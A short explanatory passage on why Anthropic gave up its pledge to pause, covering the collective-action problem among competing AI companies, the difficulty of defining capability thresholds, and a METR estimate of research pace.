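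Anthropic's point about competitors is serious. Suppose five companies contribute equally to a risk, and the risk would fall by 20 per cent if they all paused. If only one paused, it would fall by at most 4 per cent, and perhaps not at all if that company's customers and researchers moved to the others. But each of the five can reason this way, so they all continue. Conditional promises could solve this if companies could verify one another's safety measures, which outside evaluators might eventually make possible. Until then, each company can say it lacks the strong evidence about its competitors that would oblige it to delay.

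The new thresholds have been no easier to define. Anthropic's working definition in February described a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The company revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, when it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic resembles the February definition, but it used a later period for comparison and covered only well-defined tasks, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

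Anthropic gave up its pledge because of a theoretical warning. It wrote in February that the situation in which a lone pause would backfire had not yet arisen, but looked likely enough to prepare for.
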